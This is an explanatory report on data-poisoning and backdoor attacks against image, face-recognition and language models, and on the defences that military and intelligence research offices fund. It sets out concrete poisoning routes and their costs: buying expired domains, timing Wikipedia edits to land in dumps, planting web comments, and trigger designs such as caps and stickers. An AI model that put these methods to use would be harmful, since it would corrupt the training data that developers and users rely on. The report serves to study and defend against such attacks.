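# Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks on Large Training Databases, and the Defences Military Research Offices Pursue

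## What data poisoning and backdoors are, and why the US Army took them up

Data poisoning means putting altered or false records into a machine-learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. One possible result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, object or phrase, called the trigger. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms. It dates attacks on spam filters to 2008 and the first backdoor planted through training images to 2017. By 2020 the US Army was funding research on the problem because it wanted software that recognises faces and objects, and such software learns from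 more pictures than anyone can check.

### Learning from records that nobody has read

A face-recognition model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which start at random. Each training record pairs a photograph with a label, here the person's name. The training program runs the model on a photograph, calculates the error in its answer as a number called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. After many passes over the dataset, the weights settle at values with which the model reproduces most of the labels.

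The model can learn to use anything in the photograph that helps to predict the label, including a background or a hat, because this procedure does not specify that the face is what matters. The procedure also does not check whether labels are true, so false labels change the weights in the same way as true ones.

Language models learn in much the same way, except that the "label" is the next piece of text in a document. Nobody has to write labels by hand, so developers can use web-scale datasets, meaning millions or billions of items that software gathers from the internet. They use these for pretraining, the long first stage of training, and then usually adjust the model by fine-tuning, a shorter stage on a smaller, chosen dataset. Poisoned records can enter at either stage.

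Some training databases are too large for a person to check by hand. Some face databases hold more than half a billion images, according to FedScoop's February 2020 article *Army looks to block data ‘poisoning’ in facial recognition, AI*. At one second per image, looking through half a billion would take about 139,000 hours, or roughly seventy years of full-time work. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that modern data requirements make it nearly impossible to validate every training sample, so even a model trained in-house is not safe. Theirs is the final report of TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which serves the US intelligence agencies and is not a military office. TrojAI calls a backdoor a Trojan.

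Even seventy years of inspecting the records might not be enough to find the poisoned ones, because a poisoned record can be an ordinary picture of a man in a cap.

### The cap, and the same attack in symbols

The U.S. Army's *Software detects backdoor attacks on facial recognition* (2020) gives the example of a photograph of a man in a black-and-white ball cap. An adversary makes the cap a trigger, and a model that trains on the corrupted data learns to label anyone wearing such a cap as Frank Smith.

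To see why this works, suppose that the training set contains some photographs of different people, all wearing the cap and all labelled "Frank Smith". Since the cap is what the photographs share, the easiest way for training to reduce the loss on them is to associate the cap with the name. This association barely raises the loss on the rest of the dataset, where the cap rarely appears, so training on those records does not undo it.

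Put formally, let the training set hold $n$ records, of which the attacker has added or altered $m$. Write $f$ for the trained model, $t$ for the answer the attacker wants (Frank Smith) and $\tau(x)$ for the input $x$ with the trigger put in (the same face, now under the cap). The attacker has a working backdoor if, for nearly every ordinary input $x$ with correct label $y$,

$$f(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f(\tau(x)) = t,$$

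with $m$ much smaller than $n$. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, set out a definition along these lines for face recognition, with a pair of glasses as one of their triggers. They asked that the second equation hold with high probability, above 90 per cent for example.

The two demands sound as if they should get in each other's way. They mostly don't, because the loss that training minimises is a sum with two parts:

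$$\sum_{\text{clean records}} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned records}} \ell\big(f(\tau(x_j)),\, t\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one record. The trigger occurs only in the second part, so a model with enough weights can make both parts small at once. Chen and colleagues explain their simplest attack in much the same way, saying that deep networks can fit nearly all their training data, including poisoned records, and that what they fit carries over to new inputs of the same kind.

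Most experiments on backdoors report four numbers that follow from this definition. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model answers correctly, so it measures how well the first equation holds. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's answer. The poison count is $m$, and the poisoning rate is $m/n$. Chen and colleagues also measured how often a *wrong* trigger, such as a different pair of glasses, activates the backdoor. This rate should be zero for a well-made backdoor, so somebody who tries accessories at random will probably not find it.

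Ordinary testing misses the behaviour in the second equation because, as the first equation shows, the model works correctly on the normal photographs a buyer would try. The U.S. Army named this as one of two obstacles to detection. The other is that the attacker chooses the trigger's shape and size, so it may look like any harmless object, such as a hat, a flower or a sticker. Researchers on the Army's project warned that a wanted person could put on the trigger, pass for someone else and escape detection by a surveillance system.

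### Sabotage, targeted error and other ways to fool a model

A backdoor is only one of the things that poisoning can achieve. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, separate it from indiscriminate poisoning, which is general sabotage, and from targeted poisoning. A saboteur wants the model to be wrong as often as possible on everything. The survey writes this as one optimisation problem inside another:

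$$\max_{\delta}\; L(V, \theta^{*}) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^{*} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}\big(D \cup D_p^{\delta},\, \theta\big).$$

On the right, the victim trains weights $\theta$ on the clean data $D$ and the poisoned records $D_p$. On the left, the attacker picks the alterations $\delta$ to those records that make the trained weights perform as badly as possible on clean test data $V$.

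Sabotage of this kind has to counteract the clean records, because it is meant to produce different answers for the same inputs. It often takes a lot of poisoned data. According to Chen and colleagues, most work before 2017 assumed that the attacker controls a sizeable part of the training set, such as 20 per cent. Vassilev and colleagues also note that a developer who monitors standard performance figures will usually see the drop.

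In a targeted attack, the model errs on a few inputs that the attacker chooses beforehand and nobody alters later. For example, it would always identify one specific man as Frank Smith, even without the cap. A backdoor is more flexible because it works for anyone, but only if they wear the cap. Of the attacks that Vassilev and colleagues catalogue, only backdoors require the attacker to alter both the training data and the finished model's inputs.

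Few cases have been documented outside the laboratory, and they are mostly cruder than this. In 2016 Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive statements in under a day. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's filter, and someone submitted variants of a ransomware family to the VirusTotal scanning service until it misclassified that family. Vassilev and colleagues, who list all three, point out that each system kept updating itself on whatever the public sent in. Their descriptions don't suggest a planted trigger, so these incidents are evidence that people poison training data in practice, but rather weak evidence about backdoors.

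An attacker can also leave the training data alone and deceive a finished model with altered inputs, called adversarial examples. Researchers call this evasion. Earlier researchers had designed glasses that fool an unpoisoned face-recognition model, but they had to craft a special pair for each wearer. Chen and colleagues could use one ordinary pair for different people, because the weakness was already in the model. Reese and colleagues write that if a patch on an image makes a model fail badly, the cause could be either poisoning or evasion, and this complicated the programme's tests throughout. Press coverage also confuses the two. To explain why triggers are hard to find, FedScoop quoted 2014 research on unrecognisable images that neural networks confidently take for familiar objects, but that research was about finished models and involved no poisoned data.

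Someone with access to the model file can also tamper with it directly, by changing the weights or building a backdoor into the model's architecture, without touching the training data. The resulting model may behave exactly like a poisoned one, but a search of the training data would not reveal the tampering. *Truth Serum* (2022), which is mainly about using poisoning to extract private data, also notes that backdoors can enter through the supply chain.

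### What the attacker controls

How alarming a result is depends heavily on what the experimenters allowed the attacker to do. In the most restricted case, the attacker can supply records but someone else labels them. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file, but antivirus tools decide what it is. An attacker under this restriction cannot label a stranger's photograph "Frank Smith" and can only make subtle changes to correctly labelled pictures. Vassilev and colleagues report that these clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned records, but they consider it more realistic to assume that the attacker does not control the labels.

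An attacker who controls both records and labels has an easier job. Chen and colleagues typically describe this attacker as an insider, a single compromised member of a data-collection team who knows neither the model's design nor the rest of the training data. Other studies assume the attacker knows both fully, which is seldom realistic but gives a worst case for testing defences.

The most powerful attacker controls the training itself, as an outside firm does when a customer without enough computing power hires it to train a model. As Cinà and colleagues observe, the customer never learns what data the firm used and can only check the model's accuracy on held-back examples. That check would catch sabotage that lowers the model's accuracy in general, but it misses a backdoor. A high attack success rate under these conditions shows that a model can hold a backdoor, but it is not evidence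 that a stranger could plant one by putting a few pictures on the internet.

### The two-way street

In January 2020 the US Army publicised work on backdoor detection that the Army Research Office had paid for at Duke University. The office is part of the Army's research laboratory and funds outside scientists. According to Duke University's *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Artificial Neural Networks*, the money came from the office's cybersecurity programme. The next month MaryAnne Fields, the office's programme manager for intelligent systems, told FedScoop that countering backdoors and data poisoning was a high priority for her. She said using a large database is "a two-way street", because it gives the adversary an opportunity to inject poison.

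Fields also described what she called natural triggers, features that cause errors because of accidental patterns in the data rather than an attack. Suppose that every photograph of a man labelled "Frank" shows him in a hat. The model then has no way to separate the man from the hat using its training data. It may call every man in a hat Frank, or fail to recognise Frank when he takes the hat off. Fields said such problems become more prevalent when there is little data. There is therefore a trade-off, in which more images mean more chance of an attack and fewer mean more accidental triggers. That explicit trade-off is partly the reporter's wording, but Fields's quoted remarks support both halves.

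In the Army's hat example, an adversary makes the model link a cap to Frank Smith, while in Fields's the link arises by chance. Either way, the model gives the wrong name to a stranger in a hat. Reese and colleagues found that models do learn such shortcuts without an attacker's help (their illustration is cows that always appear on grass), and that an attacker could exploit them like planted triggers. A search for backdoors in a finished model will therefore probably find some that nobody planted.

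Both halves of the trade-off need to be stated more precisely before anyone can test them. For natural triggers, the number of records probably matters only as a rough measure of their variety. A dozen pictures of Frank without his hat might do much to fix the problem, while a thousand more of him wearing it would not help.

A larger database usually draws on more sources, which gives an attacker more chances to insert poisoned records, but it also surrounds each poisoned record with more clean ones. Whether it is easier to backdoor depends on how the number of poisoned records an attacker needs changes as the dataset grows. If a backdoor requires a fixed poisoning rate, say 0.1 per cent, then an attacker needs 12 records in a set of 12,000 photographs and 500,000 in a set of half a billion. Size would then offer protection, and Fields's worry about large databases would be overstated. If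 a backdoor requires a fixed number of records instead, the same 12 would be enough in both sets, and each added photograph would give the attacker another opening without making the attack harder.

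## What studies of real datasets show about how poisoned records get in

An attacker who needs only a dozen poisoned records still has to get them into a dataset that other people assemble. In most research on poisoning, the attacker can already alter the training set, and the question is how much damage follows. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied whether a stranger could get altered records into a real dataset. Without changing any data themselves, they measured how much of ten published image datasets, and of Wikipedia's archive copies, somebody with a small budget could have changed.

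Measurements of this kind can show that an attacker could alter a dataset's records and what it would cost, but not whether anyone has done so. They also can't show what a model would learn from the altered records, which Carlini and colleagues examined in a separate training test.

### Datasets that are only lists of addresses

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses where the images can be found. LAION-5B, for example, has about five billion addresses, each with a caption that software took from the surrounding web page. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and republishing them could raise privacy and copyright problems. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset therefore runs a program that visits each address and saves whatever is there.

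The program may find different content at an address than the maintainers found. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this gap split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and the people who download from it see different pictures. The gap is easy to exploit because a domain name goes back on sale if its holder stops paying a recurring fee. A new owner then decides what every old address on that domain returns, while the dataset's list still points to those addresses.

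The attacker cannot edit the captions, which are part of the published list, and so resembles the restricted attacker who supplies records but not labels. In practice this restriction is weak, because the attacker can choose which lapsed addresses to buy by their captions. If the list pairs a lapsed address with Frank Smith's name, the new owner can put a stranger's photograph there, which makes the label false without changing its text.

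Carlini and colleagues measured how common expired domains were in the ten datasets by looking up every domain from two data centres, in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They calculated how many images an attacker could control for $1,000 by buying the domains with the most images per dollar first. They left out domains held by resellers, since buying those is often slow and expensive. They also bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the incoming requests to see whether people still downloaded the datasets.

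| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | at least 0.02% | at least 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | at least 0.02% | at least 2 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
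| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | no figure |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |

The last three are face datasets, which pair each address with a person's name. They have the largest shares on expired domains, mainly because they are the oldest and their domains have had the most time to lapse. They are also tiny, so for $1,000 an attacker could control roughly 190 photographs in PubFig and 600 in FaceScrub, compared with about 200,000 in LAION-400M. The face datasets are therefore the most exposed if a backdoor requires a fixed poisoning rate, but the large datasets are much more exposed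 for the same money if it requires a fixed number of records.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that, at July 2023 domain prices, $60 a year would have been enough to control 0.01 per cent of the images in either LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). They chose 0.01 per cent because earlier attacks on uncurated datasets had often succeeded at that rate. The $60 covers only the domains, and the estimate assumes that the victim downloads the images after the attacker has bought the domains and does not check the images against the originals.

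A domain purchase can poison only later downloads, so somebody who saved all of LAION-400M in 2021 would be safe from a purchase in 2022. The logging servers received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers. To isolate real downloads, Carlini and colleagues counted only internet addresses that fetched at least 90 per cent of the dataset's images on the researchers' six domains, including at least one from each domain. At least half of an address's requests also had to be for those images. They counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, though the paper gives the logging period as twelve months in one place and six in another. The count is probably low, because it misses anyone who spread a download over several machines. It doesn't show what the downloaders did with the images.

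Even a newly released dataset can be vulnerable. COYO-700M was released while the study was under way, and on that day $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1 per cent of its images. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect the web addresses, and some of the earliest had lapsed by then. The billion-image collections are downloaded in full less often than smaller ones, but other researchers build popular subsets from them, so a poisoned address can pass into datasets whose users never handled the original list.

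### What 1,000 swapped pictures did to a model

Controlling some of a dataset's images helps an attacker only if a model learns from them. Carlini and colleagues tested whether this happens on a copy of LAION-400M, using a CLIP model, which converts pictures and captions into points in one shared space. Training moves each picture's point towards its caption's point. To classify a new picture, the user gives the model a list of possible labels and picks the one whose point is closest to the picture's.

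The researchers chose ten labels, such as "apple", that each appeared in the captions of at least 1,000 images hosted on cheap expired domains. For each label, they replaced 1,000 of those images with a single unrelated picture. For "apple", the model therefore processed the same picture 1,000 times in each pass over the data, always with a caption that mentioned apples, and each update moved its representation of the picture closer to "apple". A person checking only the captions would have found nothing wrong, because they were unchanged.

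After training, the model gave the false label to six of the ten pictures. In a parallel test, Carlini and colleagues paired harmless pictures with captions that the dataset marked as unsafe. A safety filter for the image generator Stable Diffusion classed nine out of ten of them as not safe for work.

The figure people usually quote, 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, represents the 1,000 copies used for each picture. The 60 per cent success rate means the attack worked on six of ten pictures in one trained model, so a second run could easily have given five or eight. All twenty attacks shared that model to save computing time, so the swapped images totalled up to 20,000, or 0.005 per cent of the dataset. This was also targeted poisoning, without a trigger. The model made its mistake on a picture it had seen many times, which is easier to cause than an error on any new picture containing a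 trigger, such as a cap on a stranger's head.

Even so, the test gives reason not to rely on a dataset's size for protection. The earlier work behind the 0.01 per cent yardstick used a dataset of 3 million images, where that rate comes to about 300 pictures. In a dataset more than a hundred times larger, the same rate would have required about 40,000 pictures, but 1,000 per target often sufficed, even though the attacker could no longer write the captions. The two attacks differ in too many ways to establish a general rule.

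### Why a complete defence goes unused

Split-view poisoning has a known remedy. The maintainer computes a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the file, and publishes it beside the address. If $x_i$ is the image the maintainer saw and $x_i'$ the one that arrives later, the downloading program keeps the image only when

$$H(x_i') = H(x_i).$$

Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so any swapped picture fails the check as long as the maintainer computed the hash before the attacker took over the address.

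Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where the paper appeared, objected that the attack works only where standard protection is absent, and so exposes no fundamental flaw in any established defence. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked this protection, and that there was a reason for its absence.

A hash check throws away a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of CC-3M, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million captioned images. When they downloaded it again in 2023, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had presumably changed for ordinary reasons, such as a website recompressing or cropping its pictures. A developer who insists on the check keeps only a third of the original dataset.

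A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of the images. But an attacker could get around it, because researchers have shown how to alter an image so that its perceptual hash matches that of another. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, but Carlini and colleagues do not count them as protection.

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B published cryptographic hashes. Carlini and colleagues also added a checking option to img2dataset, a program that appeared to send about three quarters of the requests to their domains. But hashes protect only the people who check them. PubFig and FaceScrub had come with hashes for years, yet of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one checked them. According to Carlini and colleagues, LAION's maintainers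 made the hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

That was the position when the paper was finalised for the 2024 conference. Even a list of datasets that publish hashes would not show how well protected developers are in 2026, because each img2dataset user chooses at each download whether to check the hashes.

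### An edit that outlives its correction

Model developers get Wikipedia's text from dumps, the complete archive copies that the encyclopedia publishes instead of letting crawlers copy the live site for training data. Editors undo a good deal of vandalism within minutes, but their corrections change only the live article. If a dump captured the article while the false text was up, that text stays in the dump permanently and reaches everyone who trains on it.

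Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning. The attacker needs to control an article only briefly, when it is copied. In the period they studied, that time was predictable because the copying of English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a documented order, at a pace that hardly varied between dumps.

They estimated how often such an edit would end up in the dump without making any edits. An edit fails if it comes after the article has been copied, or if it comes so early that an editor removes it first. With $D$ for the set of articles, the estimate is

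$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{the edit to article } i \text{ precedes the copying}\big]\,\big(1 - p_i\big),$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and $p_i$ is the chance that editors undo the change before the copying reaches it. To find $p_i$, Carlini and colleagues went through the edits of 18 months, from January 2021 to June 2022, and identified corrections by the words that editors use to describe them. Roughly a third of corrections came more than an hour after the edit they undid. The result for English Wikipedia was 6.5 per cent.

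The Wikipedia figure is more safely read as the chance that a single malicious edit gets into the copy, about one in fifteen. Carlini and colleagues describe it as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, and people often read it that way. But an attacker could not edit every article at once, because Wikipedia limits the rate of edits and blocks addresses used for abuse. The calculation ignores both and assumes the best possible timing, which the researchers picked with hindsight. Other assumptions make the figure too low. The attacker gets one attempt per article, and wherever the moment of copying was uncertain, Carlini and colleagues took the value least favourable to the attacker. The data on corrections also leaves out edits that nobody noticed, which a careful attacker would try to make.

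Repeating the estimate for 35 other language editions of Wikipedia gave a median of 8.2 per cent and a range of 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with 22 of them easier to poison than the English edition. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict. Their vulnerability matters more than the difference in percentages suggests, because multilingual training sets tend to depend more heavily on Wikipedia. English datasets vary widely in how much they depend on it. Wikipedia supplied over 75 per cent of the words used to train the language model BERT, but only 1.5 per cent of the Pile, a later collection of text.

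Wikipedia could defend itself by copying its articles in random order over a longer period. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so if the copying were spread over 24 hours, they would usually revert a malicious edit before the article was copied, provided the attacker could not predict when that would happen. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would protect 89.5 per cent of articles. Wikipedia could also hold back the finished dump for a while and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent, leaving a fifth as many in the dump.

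Either change has far smaller drawbacks than hash checks, because no good data is lost. The dump would be slower or slightly out of date, and the second option would need some work by moderators. Both depend on somebody noticing the edit, so they offer little protection for articles that few people watch, or against changes that look correct to a human reader. An attacker could also weaken them by using many accounts to restore deleted text. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out. Carlini and colleagues do not report that the dumps have changed.

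### Comments on other people's pages

Neither remedy is available for most of the text used to train a modern language model, which comes largely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no moderators and no trusted original to compare a page with. They suggest that developers might accept a caption only if it appears with the same image on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them, but they leave the details to later work.

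Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, argue that the attention to Wikipedia has been misplaced, since it makes up 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open pretraining dataset. They looked instead at comment sections, where strangers can add text to pages they do not own. Text in a comment has to pass through several stages before a model can learn from it, and they estimated the chance of success as a product:

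$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page takes comments}) \times P(\text{crawler saves the text}) \times P(\text{filters keep the page}).$$

Researchers detected a comment system on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. To avoid posting anything on live websites, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of the pages with their own text. The software that turns web pages into plain text preserved 71.9 per cent of these replacements. The filters that developers use to remove junk, foreign-language pages and poor writing then kept 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages. Multiplying the three rates gives the share of all pages on which a planted comment would get through, which is 0.13 per cent, or about one page in 750.

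The filters mostly rejected pages for low quality, and the planted text made little difference. They discarded over 94 per cent of pages with planted text and 92.8 per cent of pages with ordinary comments.

In one set of experiments on language models, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor. If 0.13 per cent of the pages an attacker comments on reach the final dataset, getting that many documents in would require comments on nearly 200,000 pages. Graf and colleagues allow for a range of 100,000 to a million and consider this feasible with automated posting. Their first factor favours the attacker because it treats every page with a comment system as open, although some systems require an account, and a moderator or spam filter may delete a comment before the crawler arrives. In their comparison with Wikipedia, comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes, but only if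 somebody commented on more than about half of the pages in the archive that allow it.

Graf and colleagues also examined automated advertising, which lets anyone pay to have content appear across many websites. They found that this content does not reach the training data, because crawlers do not save the advertisements' text. They also tested the practice of having a language model rewrite web pages before training. Rewriting removed poison that looked artificial, such as strings of nonsense, but about two thirds of the false claims in ordinary prose kept their meaning.

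Filters for computer code can also miss deliberate errors, because they check whether a file looks like normal code and were not designed to check whether it is correct. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied Poison Fountain, a service that feeds AI crawlers plausible text and code with deliberate mistakes. They found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5 per cent of its code samples. Yet 93.6 per cent of the samples passed the filters published by the developers of the code model StarCoder2, compared with 95.0 per cent of real code. In another test, a trivial change of punctuation raised the share of machine-generated filler text that survived filtering from 16.4 to 91.9 per cent.

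### Labellers, insiders and shared repositories

All of these attackers are outsiders. Carlini and colleagues assume that the people who maintain, collect and download a dataset are honest, and Graf and colleagues give their attacker no access to the developer's systems. A contractor hired to label photographs could poison the data without any of these tricks, by typing the wrong name. Hashes would not reveal this, because the picture is unchanged. The insider imagined by Chen and colleagues could add whole records in the same way.

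Researchers can look up expired domains, but they have no similar way to count dishonest labellers, so there are no comparable figures for these routes. Experiments can show what such a person could achieve, but not how often it happens. Carlini and colleagues propose a public log of each dataset's addresses, captions and hashes, modelled on the existing logs for website security certificates. A dishonest maintainer could then no longer give different versions to different customers unnoticed, and outsiders could look for wrong captions. The log would not protect private datasets, the kind that a company or an army would probably have its own contractors label.

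A single break-in at a shared repository could expose datasets that many developers use. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the field, disclosed in 2024 that intruders had accessed members' authentication secrets on Spaces, its platform for demonstration apps (Gülen, 2024, *It’s official, HuggingFace was hacked*). Stolen credentials may let a thief alter files, but Gülen's report does not describe any altered data. After a more serious intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public datasets or models.

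### Whether anyone has done it

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that somebody had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. They searched for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and whose pictures had also changed. They found one among the CC-3M domains with more than ten images. A reseller had bought it and was returning an advertisement in place of every picture. Two other candidates still belonged to their original owners.

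The researchers found no case of poisoning in LAION-400M, but the search was harder there because 183 million of its images, spread over most of its domains, had changed in some way by August 2022. They therefore examined a sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes. An attacker who altered a few hundred pictures on a small website could have escaped this search. The study searched only two of the ten datasets and ended in 2022, so it is decent evidence only against large-scale poisoning of those two before that date.

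Four years later, direct evidence shows that people have deliberately put junk into training data, and most of those responsible are not spies or criminals. Some artists and website owners object to AI companies taking their work and have built tools to deter them. Nightshade, which alters pictures so that image generators learn false associations from them, had 250,000 downloads within five days of its release. Zhang and colleagues tracked the output of three tools that produce text or code: Poison Fountain and two "tarpits", which slow crawlers down by leading them into an endless maze of generated pages.

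Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from these tools in Common Crawl, at three web addresses that users had mentioned on Reddit. They also found one page from a tarpit called Nepenthes in FineWeb, a published dataset for pretraining language models. The true numbers are probably higher, because the count misses sites whose operators kept quiet about them. But the FineWeb page comes from a tool meant to exhaust crawlers, so it is more like junk data than an attack on a model. The researchers do not show that any of this material changed a model's behaviour, and they do not describe a common trigger in it. Without a common trigger, assorted errors would not be expected to form a backdoor.

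The most widely reported case of suspected poisoning by a state involves Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that repackage material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots with 15 false stories from the network, according to UNITED24 Media. The chatbots repeated the network's claims 33 per cent of the time, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*.

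Other organisations took this as proof of poisoned training data. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, and these enter the training data of major chatbots, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. But Sadeghi and Blachez had written that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests that the chatbots found the articles by searching the web while composing answers, as many chatbots do. A chatbot may repeat a false page it finds this way without any change to its weights, and the problem ends when the page is removed. This is not data poisoning, in which false text in the training data affects the weights and continues to affect answers after the original page has disappeared.

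For the peer-reviewed study *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 in April 2025. They asked each question from both Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8 per cent), and only four of those used the site to support the claim. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for choosing obscure ones meant to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

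The 5 per cent and 33 per cent figures contradict each other less directly than they seem to, because NewsGuard tested ten chatbots instead of four and used mostly different questions. Only five of the other study's 13 questions came from NewsGuard, and another three concerned claims the press had already widely debunked, which a chatbot should get right.

The researchers argue that chatbots cite Pravda because of data voids, topics on which a search turns up little else. They note that nearly all the citations came from questions about obscure details, whereas successful poisoning should have produced citations across all kinds of questions. The citations do suggest live search, since a chatbot that links to a page has most likely just retrieved it. The argument from obscure questions is weaker. If hardly anyone has written about a laboratory in Armenia, the training data will also contain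 few accurate articles to offset false ones, so a poisoned model might go wrong on the same questions. The researchers also acknowledge that somebody can create a data void on purpose, and that they tested too few answers to generalise with confidence.

Neither audit examined what the models had trained on. Asking the same models the same questions with web search turned off would separate the two explanations much better, because any Pravda story a model still repeated could not have come from a page it had just looked up.

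## Experiments on image and face recognition: how altered records plant a trigger

Researchers who study backdoors usually poison a dataset themselves, train a model on it and measure what the model does. Early experiments mostly used pictures, where a trigger is easy to add and see.

### A yellow square on a stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) began their *BadNets* experiments with handwritten digits. They picked some training images at random, made copies with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and gave the copies a false label. They trained a standard network on both the originals and the copies, then tested it on new digits with and without the pixel.

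They did this for all 90 pairs of true and false digits. The error on ordinary digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a clean network, and at least 99.9 per cent of the digits with the pixel got the false label. The attack still worked when the copies made up only 10 per cent of the training set.

Next they used a dataset of 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs, divided into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note, and they labelled stop signs bearing it as speed-limit signs. The network misread 90.3 per cent of stop signs with the square, 94.2 per cent with the bomb and 93.7 per cent with the flower. Average accuracy on unaltered images was 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 per cent respectively, compared with 90.0 per cent for an unpoisoned network. With the bomb as trigger, accuracy on ordinary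 speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent, a drop that the average obscures but a careful buyer might have noticed.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. A single photograph is little evidence of how often the trick would work from a moving car. The researchers also assumed a powerful attacker, a firm hired to train the model, and in some of the digit tests they had to adjust the training settings before the attack worked.

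### Why training picks up the pattern

A model with a single layer is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose it multiplies the brightness $x_{ij}$ of each pixel $j$ in image $i$ by a weight $w_j$, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability $p_i$ that the image belongs to the attacker's target label. With the usual loss, one training step changes each weight in proportion to

$$\Delta w_j \;\propto\; \sum_i (y_i - p_i)\, x_{ij},$$

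where $y_i$ is 1 if the record carries the target label and 0 if it does not. For an ordinary pixel the terms partly cancel, because pen strokes cross it in several different digits. The trigger pixel is different. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so $x_{ij} = 0$ there and the clean records contribute nothing to the sum. Every poisoned record contributes a positive amount until the model is certain of the target label. The weight therefore keeps growing until the trigger outweighs the shape of the digit.

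This gives some reason to think that clean records don't weaken the backdoor, however many there are. The argument is weaker if the trigger also occurs in clean records. Photos of people in ball caps labelled with their own names would contribute negative terms, so a rare object makes a better trigger than a common one. Deep networks also complicate the argument, because many features share the same weights. Even so, Gu and colleagues found three groups of units in a late layer of their traffic-sign network that were active only when the trigger was present.

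### What survived retraining

Developers often retrain part of a finished model for their own task. To test whether a backdoor survives this, Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American signs, kept the layers that extract visual features, and retrained the final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network correctly classified 74.9 per cent of ordinary signs and 61.6 per cent of signs with the yellow square. A network retrained from a clean original scored 72.7 and 70.2 per cent respectively.

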